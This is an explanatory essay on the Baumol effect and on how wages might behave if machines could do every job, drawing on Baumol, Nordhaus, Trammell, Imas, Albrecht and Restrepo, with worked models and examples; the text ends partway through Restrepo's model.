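# Wages and outside options when machines can do every job

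## How service wages come to follow the rest of the economy

The Baumol effect is a rise in pay for jobs that have not become more productive, which occurs because their employers must match the pay in jobs that have. It is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed the idea in the 1960s while studying the finances of theaters and orchestras. Pay depends on both what workers produce and their outside option, the best alternative they have if the present job falls through. Employers have outside options too, such as another applicant or a machine. The effect helps explain why barbers, teachers and musicians earn far more than their predecessors did for much the same hour of work. It operates only while someone else wants to hire them, and economists have begun to ask what would happen to wages under full substitution, the state in which machines can do every paid task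 at some finite cost, whether or not using them is worthwhile.

Baumol and his co-author William Bowen used a concert as their standard example. In a passage from their 1966 book *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, reprinted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observed that industry had cut the labor needed to make a car, while a 45-minute Schubert quartet still took four players, or three hours of labor. In *Why Are the Prices So Damn High* (2019), the economists Helland and Tabarrok put dollar figures on a similar piece. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four people 40 minutes to play in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.66 hours of labor. Between those years, the average production worker's hourly wage rose 23-fold after inflation, from $1.14 to $26.44. The hours spent on one performance could have earned $3.02 in production work in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010.

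Helland and Tabarrok base these figures on the production wage, as a stand-in for what the players give up by playing, rather than on musicians' actual fees. They expect that using skilled workers' wages would change the dollar amounts more than the ratio. They also point out that the performance has become more expensive but no less affordable, because a production worker had to work about 2.66 hours to pay for it in both years.

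Barbers are the other stock example, and their record is messier. A haircut takes about as long as it did in 1900, yet barbers live much better now. Part of the gain came as time off. Around 1930, union barbers in 63 American cities worked a median week of more than 57 hours, according to *The Barber and Beauty Shop Industries*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter. But Helland and Tabarrok find essentially no increase since 1960 in the average real income of barbers, whom they group with beauticians and manicurists, while physicians' real income tripled. The median barber earned $10.46 an hour in the *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* survey and $18.37 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pay rose 76 percent and consumer prices about 65 percent, so real hourly pay rose only about 6 percent.

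This probably doesn't count against Baumol, though it does narrow the claim. Bus drivers' real incomes have also not grown since 1960, and the median income across all workers has risen only modestly. A barber's pay seems to follow pay in the jobs a barber could actually get, and pay in many of those jobs has stagnated too. Growth elsewhere in the economy raises a barber's pay only by raising pay in those jobs.

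### Baumol's two-sector model

The formal version is short. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. In sector one, output per hour of labor never changes. In sector two it grows at a constant compound rate r. If L1 and L2 are the hours that people work in each sector, then the two outputs at time t are

Y1 = a · L1

Y2 = b · L2 · e^(rt)

where a and b are constants and e^(rt) is the factor by which sector two's productivity has grown. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, which rises in step with productivity in sector two:

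W(t) = W · e^(rt)

Baumol ignores every cost except labor, so the cost of one unit of output is simply the wage bill divided by output:

C1 = W(t) · L1 / Y1 = (W/a) · e^(rt)

C2 = W(t) · L2 / Y2 = W/b

In sector two, higher output per worker offsets the higher wage, so unit cost stays constant. Nothing offsets the higher wage in sector one, so unit cost there grows at rate r without limit. The ratio of the two unit costs, C1/C2 = (b/a) · e^(rt), does not depend on the path of wages. If money wages stayed constant, factory goods would get cheaper at rate r, and the service would still become more expensive relative to them.

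Suppose a small town has several factories and several barbershops. A factory worker makes $20 of goods an hour, and a haircut takes an hour. Factories compete for workers and pay $20 an hour, so barbershops must also pay $20, and they charge $20 a haircut. Then factory productivity doubles, so an hour's work makes $40 of goods at the old prices. The factories bid against one another for workers until the wage reaches $40. Barbers still earning $20 can double their pay by taking factory jobs, so shops that don't raise wages lose their barbers. Customers compete for the remaining appointments, and the price of a haircut rises until shops can afford to pay $40. A haircut then costs $40, even though a barber still gives only one an hour.

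The barber still earns what the work is worth, the economist John Cochrane argues in *Cost divergence* (2019). A worker's marginal product is the extra output that one more hour of work adds, and Cochrane separates its physical quantity from its value. The barber's physical marginal product is still one haircut, but its value has doubled because customers now pay $40 for it, and the barber earns exactly that.

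The barber's real wage, meaning what an hour's pay can buy, has also risen, by an amount that depends on what the barber buys. An hour's pay buys twice as many factory goods as before but still only one haircut, so the gain over a mixture of the two lies somewhere in between. If factory productivity grows at 2 percent a year, a rate Baumol uses for illustration, this doubling takes about 35 years.

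Baumol put haircuts and quartets in sector one because the labor in them is more or less the product, while in other activities labor is only a means to the product. Nobody who buys an air conditioner knows or cares how many hours went into it, but parents care a great deal about how many pupils share a teacher. He treated this distinction as a matter of degree. Jet travel, he noted, had raised the productivity of a professor flying from New York to California to give a lecture, and in a 2012 book, which *Baumol's common cold* quotes, he conceded that even live performance of a Mozart quartet had "benefited from considerable savings in time expended." The model still holds if productivity in sector one grows at some slower rate s, but the relative cost of the sector's output then rises at r − s instead of r.

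### The conditions behind the result

Because workers can move between jobs, Baumol argued, pay in one activity can lag behind pay in another for a while, but not indefinitely unless the activity is dying out. Munoz et al., in a working paper on how income divides between labor and capital, show that this requires interchangeable workers and a competitive market for them. Neither condition holds exactly. In *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), Scott Alexander gives the example of American doctors, whose numbers are limited by licensing and a shortage of training places, neither of which is controlled by the hospitals that pay them. He questioned whether medical schools would really sit empty if doctors' salaries had failed to keep up with the fastest-growing industries.

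Service wages might well not follow wages elsewhere when something caps entry to an occupation. If many more people want to be doctors than can become doctors, then doctors already earn more than it takes to keep them from leaving, and a rise in pay elsewhere reduces that margin before it raises their salaries. The tripling of physicians' incomes is therefore not clean evidence for the Baumol effect, since growing demand for care would have a similar result. Helland and Tabarrok report that the number of physicians per head more than doubled over the same period, and Cochrane takes the expansion of health care and education as a sign that demand rose while wages elsewhere were also pulling pay up. Barbers need a license in every American state too, but a license doesn't stop them from leaving, and at $18 an hour a barber has little margin to lose before another job looks better.

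**The growing sector still hires.** This condition matters most for what follows, but it is easy to miss in Baumol's equations because it is built into the form of Y2. Every extra hour of work in sector two adds b · e^(rt) of output, however many people already work there, so average output per worker equals the marginal product of one more worker. In a real factory the two can differ. A plant that runs itself, with one guard at the gate, has very high output per worker, but a second guard would add nothing, so the plant would pay nothing to hire a barber looking for a better job.

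The number of factory workers matters much less. Baumol worked through a case in which people insist on buying goods and services in fixed proportions as costs diverge. If half of all workers start in each sector, then by his formula two thirds must be in services once factory productivity has doubled, and four fifths once it has doubled again. The factory workforce shrinks toward zero. Growth of total output slows as well. If r is 2 percent a year, the economy grows at 1 percent at first, about 0.7 percent after the first doubling, and 0.4 percent after the second. The barber's wage still rises at 2 percent throughout, because any factory would take on one more person at the going rate. The Yale economist William Nordhaus emphasized the same condition in a poll of economists on the cost disease, the older name for the Baumol effect. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Diagnosing William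 Baumol’s Cost Disease*, he marked "Disagree" and added that things could go either way, depending on labor demand.

**Customers still buy the service.** At $40 some people will let their hair grow or cut it at home. If customers keep spending a fixed share of their income on haircuts, the town buys as many as before while it makes more and more goods. If they are more sensitive to price, the trade shrinks. Baumol thought that this had already happened to stately houses and fine hand-worked furniture, and that restaurants serving haute cuisine might follow. Cochrane mentions the few blacksmiths who still shoe horses and charge wealthy owners modern prices. A trade shrinks faster when its service has a close substitute, though substitutes are often less close than they look. Helland and Tabarrok compare a concert ticket at about $100 with a recording of the same piece at $10 or less, and people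 still buy the ticket.

Customers' decisions here affect how many barbers there are but not what a barber earns, as long as the factories hire the barbers who leave. If half the barbershops closed, the remaining barbers would still make $40 an hour.

### Nordhaus's test on American industries

The broad figures fit what Baumol's account predicts about prices. In Helland and Tabarrok's data, American goods prices fell by about half relative to other prices between 1950 and 2016, while service prices rose by about half. Manufacturing productivity grew six times as much as productivity in health, education and government services over roughly the same years. But a divergence between two broad sectors is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether their wages moved together, as Baumol assumed.

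Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, went through the industries one by one, with data for 1948 to 2001. The method, as Hartwig (2019), in *Further insights into 'Baumol's disease' in Japan*, restates it, rests on a single regression that Nordhaus ran for several quantities in turn:

growth of x in industry i = γ0 (industry effect) + γ1 · (productivity growth of industry i) + period effect + error

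Here x can be the industry's price, its real output, its output in money, its hours worked or its hourly wage. The coefficient γ1 measures how far x follows the industry's own productivity. For wages, it would be close to one if workers captured all of their own industry's productivity gains, and zero if pay everywhere followed the economy at large. Nordhaus averaged growth rates over long stretches between turning points of the business cycle, so that booms and slumps would not drive the result. Because he worried that official statistics measure the output of many services badly, he estimated each equation on 67 detailed industries, on 28 whose output is relatively easy to measure, and on 14 broad groups.

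Hartwig repeated the exercise for Japan, and the two sets of results are easiest to read side by side.

| Quantity | γ1 if Baumol's model holds | Nordhaus, United States, 1948–2001 | Hartwig, Japan, 1973–2005 (average γ1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | below 0 | below 0, and larger in size than in Japan | −0.63 |
| Real output | 0 | not 0: stagnant industries lost ground | 0.86 |
| Output in money | below 0 | below 0, but only marginally significant | 0.19 |
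| Hours worked | below 0 | below 0 outside manufacturing | −0.08 |
| Hourly wage | 0 | consistent with 0 | 0.13 |

The evidence is strongest for prices. Prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth in both countries, and all twelve of Hartwig's estimates for Japan were statistically significant. As services became more expensive, customers in both countries bought relatively less of them, which goes against Baumol's assumption that the two sectors keep their proportions of real output.

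In the American data, an industry's wages did not depend on its own productivity growth, so workers in industries with little or no productivity growth got raises about as large as workers in industries where productivity grew quickly. The Japanese evidence is less clear. Most of Hartwig's estimates were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, but two, both for broad industry groups, were above 0.3, and he had found much the same pattern in earlier work on the European Union. An estimate of 0.3 would mean that an industry whose productivity grows one percentage point faster each year raises its pay 0.3 points faster. Hartwig judged the test inconclusive. Because Baumol's theory predicts an estimate of zero, an imprecise estimate can seem to support it simply by being statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Japanese estimates for broad groups have standard errors of 0.14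 to 0.2, too large to distinguish no link from a moderate one.

The American and Japanese results make it fairly likely that wages mostly move together across industries. But they come from economies whose growing industries still needed workers, so they cannot show what would happen to pay if those industries stopped needing workers.

### Two ways an outside option raises pay

In the town with the factories, barbers' wages rose without bargaining. The barbershop could not hire enough barbers at $20, so it raised its offer, and then every barber got $40, including those who would never have considered factory work. Baumol's assumption of mobile labor describes this competition among employers. Chicago Booth Review gives the example of a quartet, which has to pay its cellist enough to keep the cellist from leaving.

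The other channel is bargaining within a single job. Suppose a barber brings in $50 an hour, because regulars ask for that barber by name, and could earn $40 elsewhere. Any wage between $40 and $50 leaves both the barber and the shop better off than if they parted. Where the wage falls in that range depends on patience, nerve, or a union. An offer of $45 from another shop raises the bottom of the range to $45, if the current employer believes the barber would take it. Baumol had something like this in mind when he assumed that money wages keep up with productivity. He wrote that organized labor soon learns that its productivity has risen and adjusts its demands.

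In an ordinary labor market, competition for workers and bargaining are hard to tell apart, because the same rival employer sets off both. Competition requires at least a second employer who wants the worker, but bargaining requires only that the present employer would lose something if the worker left, so a barber with no other job to go to might still earn more than the bare minimum. With no better job on offer, the bottom of the barber's range falls from $40 to the value of nonemployment, meaning what a person has to live on without a job, such as benefits, savings or a basic income. The top of the range also falls, to about $15, once a machine can give a $15 haircut that customers, including the barber's regulars, consider as good. Whether people keep any bargaining power in this position is partly an empirical question, which economists have investigated by studying individual workers'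 outside offers.

### Real wages and the labor share

The real wage can rise while the labor share, the fraction of national income paid for work, falls. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of output and pays 60 of them to its workers. Some years later, the same number of workers helps to make 300 units and receives 120. The real wage has doubled, but the labor share has dropped from 60 percent to 40 percent. Both measures are needed to see that workers gained and that the owners of capital, whose income rose from 40 units to 180, gained far more. A forecast that the labor share will fall toward zero therefore does not by itself imply that pay will fall.

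This distinction does not arise in Baumol's model. The model leaves out every cost except labor, so the labor share of income is always 100 percent and growth has to reach wages. Baumol admitted that this assumption was unrealistic and said that nothing essential depended on it. He was right for his purpose, which was to explain why services become relatively expensive. But the assumption matters a good deal for the future of wages, because in an economy that can expand by adding machines, the gains from growth can go to the machines' owners.

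In the example, the barber got a raise because a factory needed workers. Under full substitution, the factory and the barbershop can both grow by buying more machines, so no employer needs a barber and something else must set the barber's pay. One answer is that even very capable machines will be limited in number and busy with the work they do best, so people will stay scarce and their wages will keep rising. Another is that pay settles at the cost of a machine that could do the same hour of work. The bleakest answer is that this cost keeps falling until it drops below the subsistence wage, which just covers what a worker needs to live, and wages fall with it.

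## The view that people stay scarce and their wages keep rising

When a kind of machine becomes more profitable, factories build more of it, but higher wages don't produce more workers, or not for decades. Optimists about pay base their case on this difference. They argue that as machines turn out more of what machines can make, whatever still takes a person becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, much as haircuts became more expensive when factory goods became plentiful.

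### How the gains from better machines can reach workers

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that workers end up with the productivity gains from automation because the supply of capital responds to its returns and the supply of labor does not. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task people now do.

Suppose that a machine and its operator together earn $300 a day, and that the machine costs $100 a day to own. Investors will supply any number of machines at that price, so the operator gets the other $200. Then a better machine, which costs no more, raises the pair's earnings to $400. If the owner keeps the extra $100, other investors build more machines to earn the same profit. Each new machine needs an operator, so firms bid the wage up to $300. The machine then earns $100 again, and the workers get the whole gain. Tabarrok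 calls this a type of Baumol's cost disease.

The example depends on the machine needing an operator. If another machine could do the operator's job for $150 a day, no firm would pay a person more than that. The economist Pascual Restrepo bases a theory of wages on this kind of cap.

Tabarrok's main evidence is the labor share, which he puts at 50 to 60 percent of income for at least 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800. He attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as employer healthcare. But all this evidence comes from a time when production still needed people somewhere. The economist Philip Trammell made this point in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, noting that capital's share in American computers and electronics is only about 50 percent once one counts the labor all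 the way down the supply chain. The steady labor share is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if supply chains needed no people.

Tabarrok relies on comparative advantage for that case. A person has a comparative advantage in a task when they are relatively better at it than at another task, compared with a trading partner who may be better at both. Suppose an AI system could earn $500 an hour designing drugs and could also cut hair as fast as a barber. Each hour it spends cutting hair costs its owner $500, so the owner does better to hire a barber at $40. Tabarrok points out that less skilled workers have spent three centuries competing with growing numbers of people who were better at every task, and that their incomes rose a great deal. But nobody could copy a skilled person for a few dollars an hour. If owners can build enough AI systems, an additional one will earn less than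 $500 an hour designing drugs, and the barber's advantage will shrink. Commenters on the essay objected that comparative advantage guarantees a person some work, but not work that pays enough to eat.

### Trammell's model of a mild taste for human work

A firmer reason for scarcity is human-only work, meaning work that machines cannot yet do, or that buyers value because a person does it. A robot might one day play a quartet perfectly, but some listeners would still pay to hear four people play it. Trammell examined how far such tastes could support the labor share in an essay for the research group Forethought, *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). His illustration gives each person a level of satisfaction u that depends on the machine-made goods K and the human services L they consume:

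u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In the formula, machine goods can add at most 10 to satisfaction, and human services at most 1. Each further unit of either adds less than the one before. One more unit of machine goods adds 10e^(−K), and one more of human services adds e^(−L).

In a competitive market, prices stay in proportion to these additions, since otherwise people could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. Total spending on machine goods is then proportional to K × 10e^(−K), and total spending on human services to L × e^(−L). If machines make all the machine goods and people provide all the services, the labor share is

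L·e^(−L) / (L·e^(−L) + K·10e^(−K))

Now hold L at 1, because the number of people per person doesn't change, and let machines multiply.

| Machine goods per person (K) | Value of machine goods | Value of human services | Labor share | Price of a unit of human service, in machine goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% | 810 |

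The value of human services stays constant, and the labor share rises because machine goods lose value faster than they accumulate. Doubling K from 5 to 10 cuts the value of one more unit by more than 99%, so people spend far less on machine goods in total even though they have twice as many. The last column shows an extreme form of the Baumol effect. Its figures are prices at the margin, and nobody could actually trade an hour of singing for 810 units when each person has only ten.

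Trammell shows that this result holds whenever the satisfaction people get from machine goods has a ceiling, not only for the number 10 or the exponential form. The borderline case is satisfaction that grows like the logarithm of the quantity, where each doubling of the quantity halves the value of another unit and spending stays constant.

Human services are also a luxury in this model, meaning that people spend a larger fraction of their budget on them as it grows. Trammell gives the example of a society with 5 units of machine goods and 1 of human services per person, and an average budget of 1. Machine goods then cost about 0.1 a unit and human services about 0.5. Someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human services, and the fraction spent on them rises toward about five sixths as the budget grows. The labor share could therefore rise both because machines multiply and because everyone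 gets richer.

### Why standard growth models leave this out

In the usual models of automation, the labor share falls toward zero once automation goes far enough. Trammell attributes this partly to a simplification. Most of these models have a single final product, which people either consume or turn into new machines, so making a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. Under that assumption, workers keep a large share only if their work continues to limit the production of everything, including machines. But it's hard to see why anyone would insist that factory robots be made by people.

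The picture changes if machines and consumption have separate equations. In Trammell's version, people consume human services together with a fraction 1 − s of the machines' output, and the remaining fraction s goes into building machines:

C = u((1 − s)K, L)

next year's K = K + sAK − δK

Here A is how many machines one machine can build in a year, and δ is the rate at which they wear out. If A is 1, s is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the stock grows by 20 percent a year without any human work and goes from the first row of the table to the last in less than 13 years. Labor no longer limits growth in the number of machines, but it still limits the supply of what people most want to consume. Trammell notes that capital goods have already become much cheaper relative to consumption goods in recent decades, so the assumption of a constant price ratio was doubtful anyway.

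The other simplification concerns tastes. To add all consumption into one total, economists usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions (homothetic preferences). That assumption rules out luxuries, so such a model cannot show spending moving toward human services as incomes rise, whatever people's real tastes are.

### Do richer people buy more human work?

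The best-known evidence on spending patterns comes from the long movement of workers out of farming, first into manufacturing and then into services. Baumol attributed this to a price effect, the rising relative cost of services. There is also an income effect, because richer people want a different mix of things even at unchanged prices. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, tried to separate the two effects using postwar data on 39 countries, averaging 42 years each, and household surveys from the United States and India.

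For the average American household, they estimated spending elasticities of 0.37 for food at home, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. So when such a household's total spending rises by 10 percent, its spending on services rises by about 12 percent and its grocery spending by less than 4 percent. The estimates were similar for households above and below the median income, which suggests that spending on services keeps growing faster than total spending as people get richer, at least within the range of American incomes.

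They then used the country data to estimate how much of the movement of jobs each effect explained. For employment in services relative to manufacturing, income effects alone accounted for 84 percent of the within-country change that their model predicted, and price effects alone for 27 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects overlap. Crediting the entire overlap to price effects leaves 73 percent for income effects. The economists Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, and Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, both cite this result as over 75 percent and make it central to their case that people will keep finding work.

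The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The percentages divide up only the part of the change that the model predicts, and the model accounts for 57 percent of the variation in services employment relative to manufacturing. An earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart, using a different demand system, found the two effects about equal. A larger problem is that the household data of Comin and colleagues put housing, utilities and television subscriptions in the same category as health care and restaurant meals. A rich family with a large heated house and several streaming accounts therefore counts as consuming many services, even though these involve very little human work. And for most of the period nobody could have bought a haircut or a nursing shift from a machine, so the data cannot show whether people preferred human workers or had no alternative.

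Household demand for services may be stronger than national figures suggest. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) finds that as income rises, the share of services in the economy rises less than the service content of what households buy. Models that treat the two as equal therefore understate how strongly households turn to services as they get richer.

Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* measures the labor that goes into what people buy, counted along the whole supply chain. It finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labor-intensive goods, which supports the optimists. But the American labor share fell over the period Hubmer studied, even as the country became richer, because production became more capital-intensive.

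### Experiments on the human-made premium

Imas argues that people's taste for human work is deeper than a habit formed when there was no alternative. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the product, which includes the work of teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. His opening example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. He thinks people want such goods partly because others want them and can't have them, and that this desire never ends because people keep comparing themselves with others.

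He and the economist Kristof Madarász tested the desire for exclusivity directly. In the first experiment in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023), 118 people were put in groups of four, six or eight to bid real money for a custom T-shirt. In some groups, a public die roll barred one to three members from bidding. The median bid for the same shirt was $2.50 in groups where everyone could bid and $5 in groups where some could not. In a later online experiment with 100 people and an art print, the prospect of random exclusion raised the median bid by 50 percent. Neither experiment compared human work with machine work.

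Imas draws that comparison from newer work with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy than when there were many, and an AI-generated print only 21 percent more. Imas attributes the gap to bidders seeing anything AI has touched as reproducible, however few copies the seller promises. In the Patel interview he described a stronger effect, with bidders valuing the AI print the same whether there was one copy or 500. Either way, the finding is about a premium on uniqueness and doesn't directly measure how much more buyers would pay for a human teacher than for a machine that taught as well.

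Columbia Business School describes experiments by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar in which participants valued art labeled as AI-generated 62 percent lower than art labeled as human-made. The resulting paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also found that people saw more creative value in a human-labeled picture when it appeared beside AI-labeled pictures than beside other human-labeled ones. If that carries over to markets, cheap machine art might help some artists.

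Art is a favorable case for this view because buyers have always cared who painted a picture, while few people ask who packed their groceries. Imas conceded in the interview that economists do not have the data they need. They would have to offer people a service done entirely by machine and the same service with one task left to a person, and measure what the person adds. He also thinks singers and dancers are the wrong model for relational jobs. A doctor whose paperwork, scheduling and diagnosis were automated would still hold a relational job if patients paid the doctor to deliver the news and support them. If patients would pay for that, human-only work could survive in many occupations that consist mostly of other tasks.

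Michael Wong's *The Skill Content of AI* (2026) gives a reason for wages to keep rising that doesn't depend on buyers' taste for human work. Wong argues that AI learns from records, and that no record contains what a teacher senses when a student has shut down. His model therefore includes tasks that AI cannot take over however cheap computing gets, and wages for the skills those tasks use rise as everything else gets cheaper. He mentions IKEA, whose chatbot came to resolve about 47 percent of customer inquiries while the company retrained 8,500 call-center workers as remote interior designers. But Wong assumes that these tasks will always need people, which is contestable. Machines that work alongside teachers and patients would collect a record of what happened, and they might learn to respond well without feeling what the teacher feels. If machines could do every job, none of Wong's tasks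 would be protected, and people would keep only the tasks where buyers want a person.

### Albrecht's floor under the labor share

When automation makes something cheaper, the money people save goes somewhere else. Albrecht asks how much human labor it pays for there, counting everyone who helps to make, move or sell the product. A cup of coffee, for example, takes the work of a barista, a roaster, a trucker and a farmer. Demand for human labor would reach zero only if no product in the economy needed human work at any stage.

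He then puts a number on a very bad case. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of spending entirely, and the other 15 percent goes to things with at least 30 percent human labor in them, such as elder care, surgery, live performance and skilled trades. The labor share is then at least

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but both inputs are suppositions. Albrecht calls the result the lowest possible bound, and it is one only for someone who already accepts the 15 and the 30. If human-intensive spending shrank to 5 percent of the total, the same calculation would give 1.5 percent.

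Pay can also fall even if the labor share has a floor. If the labor share is 60 percent today and falls to 4.5 percent, the economy must grow about thirteenfold to keep workers' total pay unchanged. That takes roughly 130 years at 2 percent growth a year, and about 14 at 20 percent. Pay could rise a good deal if growth comes first, and Albrecht makes this point when he distinguishes a falling labor share from falling demand for labor. If the share fell quickly and growth lagged, most workers could become much poorer.

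A floor under the total labor share also doesn't determine who receives it. Trammell says a few top entertainers might hold up the labor share while typical pay kept shrinking as a fraction of income. He also says his worries about inequality would be more or less unchanged if the share stabilized somewhere below 5 percent. Albrecht can therefore present a labor share of 4.5 percent as reassuring, while Trammell can present it as grounds for concern.

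### Trammell's case against his own illustration

Trammell shows how human services could come to dominate spending, but argues that they probably won't. He expects the labor share to approach zero in the long run. He thinks the most straightforward models imply that wages will still rise, though he allows that they might fall to zero.

Other things besides people are scarce. Land is the standard example of a fixed factor, an input whose quantity nobody can increase much at any price. Trammell lists others that could absorb spending in the same way as human services: minerals, natural beaches, historical artifacts, uncrowded roads and flight paths, and anything under patent. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy today. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, including less than 0.6 percent in wages, so there is no obvious reason to expect singers to gain a larger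 share of spending than lithium.

People may also keep spending on some machine-made goods however plentiful they become, because each buyer wants more than their rivals have. Legal services, weapons, advertising and cybersecurity are all partly like this. If only a buyer's share of the total matters, doubling the total halves the price, and spending on the good stays level. That would keep the labor share from reaching 100 percent but would not drive it to zero. War could reduce the labor share further. If the side with more machines nearly always won, another weapon would be worth as much in a large arsenal as in a small one, and military spending could grow without limit as a share of income.

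Time is a less familiar constraint, and I think it is underrated in the optimists' accounts.

 Listening to a singer takes an evening, which the listener could have spent on something else. Trammell changes the formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1, every hour with a human performer displaces more enjoyment than it brings, and people choose none of it even if it is free. With N at 2, that happens once K passes about 0.7. The switch is this abrupt only because the formula is so simple, but the mechanism is familiar. Many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber, and Trammell expects that rich people who do would not take the Uber even if it were free. Appetite and room in the house impose similar limits. A human-cooked dinner, for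 example, displaces another dinner. The argument is weaker for services that take no extra time, such as nursing, because a patient has to spend the hour in the hospital whether a human or a machine provides the care.

Trammell's longest objection is that people keep inventing new products to spend money on. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend everything on singers. After a thousand years of growth, the share of spending that goes to singers is still close to zero, because people invented cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has under 20 percent now, although no other company is allowed to make it and plenty of people love it. Its share fell because rivals kept inventing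 new drinks, not because they flooded the market with one substitute.

In the formula, invention raises the ceiling on what machine goods can offer:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With N at 10, K at 100 and L at 1, the labor share is 99 percent, as in the last row of the table. If inventors have also raised N to 100, the share is 1 percent. But pay need not have fallen. When K and N both grow from 10 to 100, the labor share drops from 9 percent to 1 percent, while a unit of human service still buys exactly one unit of machine goods, and those goods are better than before. Trammell's strongest argument against a high labor share is therefore a much weaker argument against rising real wages.

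Imas accepts much of this. He claims that spending and jobs will move toward the relational sector, and he allows that the overall labor share may shrink. He cites current spending by American households, where the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio is larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that rich people today are choosing from the products that exist today. A medieval lord with forty times the average income spent lavishly on human attention, but his spending is a poor guide to the budget of an ordinary American now, who is far richer than medieval people were and has other things to buy.

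Trammell has the stronger argument about performers. It is less clear who is right about the broader group of teachers, nurses, carers and hospitality workers, since Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational jobs, and a thousand years of invention has hardly reduced the demand for care. But people hold those jobs partly because no machine has been able to do them, and nobody knows how many patients and parents would still pay for a person once a machine could do the work.

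### Who would buy the services

If most people earned their living by providing services to one another, they would still need food, houses and electricity from the machine economy. Patel raised this problem in the interview. When a barber pays a therapist, the money stays among workers, but when either of them buys groceries, it goes to the owners of machines and land. Workers get that money back only if the owners buy human services.

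A little algebra makes the dependence plain. Let W be the total pay of people who provide human services and R the income of the owners. Workers spend a fraction a of their pay on one another's services, and owners spend a fraction b of their income on them. Since workers' pay is whatever both groups spend on services,

W = aW + bR, and so W = bR / (1 − a)

If workers spend 60 percent of their pay on one another and owners spend 10 percent of their income on human services, wages W are a quarter of the owners' income R, and the labor share is 20 percent. If owners spend 1 percent, the labor share is about 2.4 percent. If they spend nothing, W is zero, because workers' purchases from one another multiply the owners' spending, here by 2.5, but cannot replace it. Workers could then still cut each other's hair, but they would have nothing to trade for what the machines grow and build.

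Pay could rise even as the owners lost interest, if their income grew fast enough. If R grew a hundredfold while b fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, W would still grow tenfold. Pay is at greater risk if owners hardly consume at all. Patel observed that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock, where it pays for data centers. Today an owner who invests rather than consumes still employs people, because building a data center takes workers. Once machines build machines, only consumption would employ people. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating also save the most, so over time they would come to hold most of the wealth, and their tastes would determine most of the spending.

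Imas answered that returns on investment would fall as capital became abundant, which would encourage owners to spend. Imas also said that rich industrialists have usually wanted other people's admiration and built libraries to get it. Patel responded that industrialists also died and left their money to heirs who spent it. Fortunes held by trusts, or by people who live much longer, might not disperse this way.

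The answer also depends on how many people own the machines. If pensions, shares or public transfers gave most households part of the machines' income, the barber's customers would include ordinary households, and demand for human services would not depend on the tastes of a few very rich people. These households would also have some income if nobody wanted to pay for their work. Trammell suggested in the interview that a government could spread ownership by levying a broad tax, buying shares with the revenue and distributing them to everyone.

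## The view that wages settle at the cost of the replacing machine

The optimistic view of pay depends on work that only humans can do. If none remains, pay can't exceed the cost of a machine that does the job equally well. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that as the stock of machines keeps growing, pay settles at the value of the computing capacity that a person saves by working. Pay stays above zero, and on average above its level before any machines arrived, but it stops rising with the economy.

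Restrepo wrote the chapter for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research, and he sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

### Two ways to do the same work

In the model, output depends on how much of each kind of work the economy completes, from bookkeeping to bridge repair. People can do the work, and so can compute, the stock of computing capacity together with the energy and hardware that machines need to act. For any one kind of work,

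X = L + Q / c

Here X is the amount of work done, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute owners devote to it, and c is the compute a machine needs to match one hour of human work. If c is 10, 50 units of compute do the same work as five hours of human work. The model also has constant returns to scale, meaning doubling every kind of work doubles output.

The results rest on two assumptions. The first is full substitution, which means that for every kind of work, c eventually becomes a finite number and stays there. Machines may still not do every job, because c may be so large for some jobs that the compute is worth more elsewhere. The second is that total compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. Restrepo puts the world's capacity at about 10^15 operations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 now, and cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54 in the long run.

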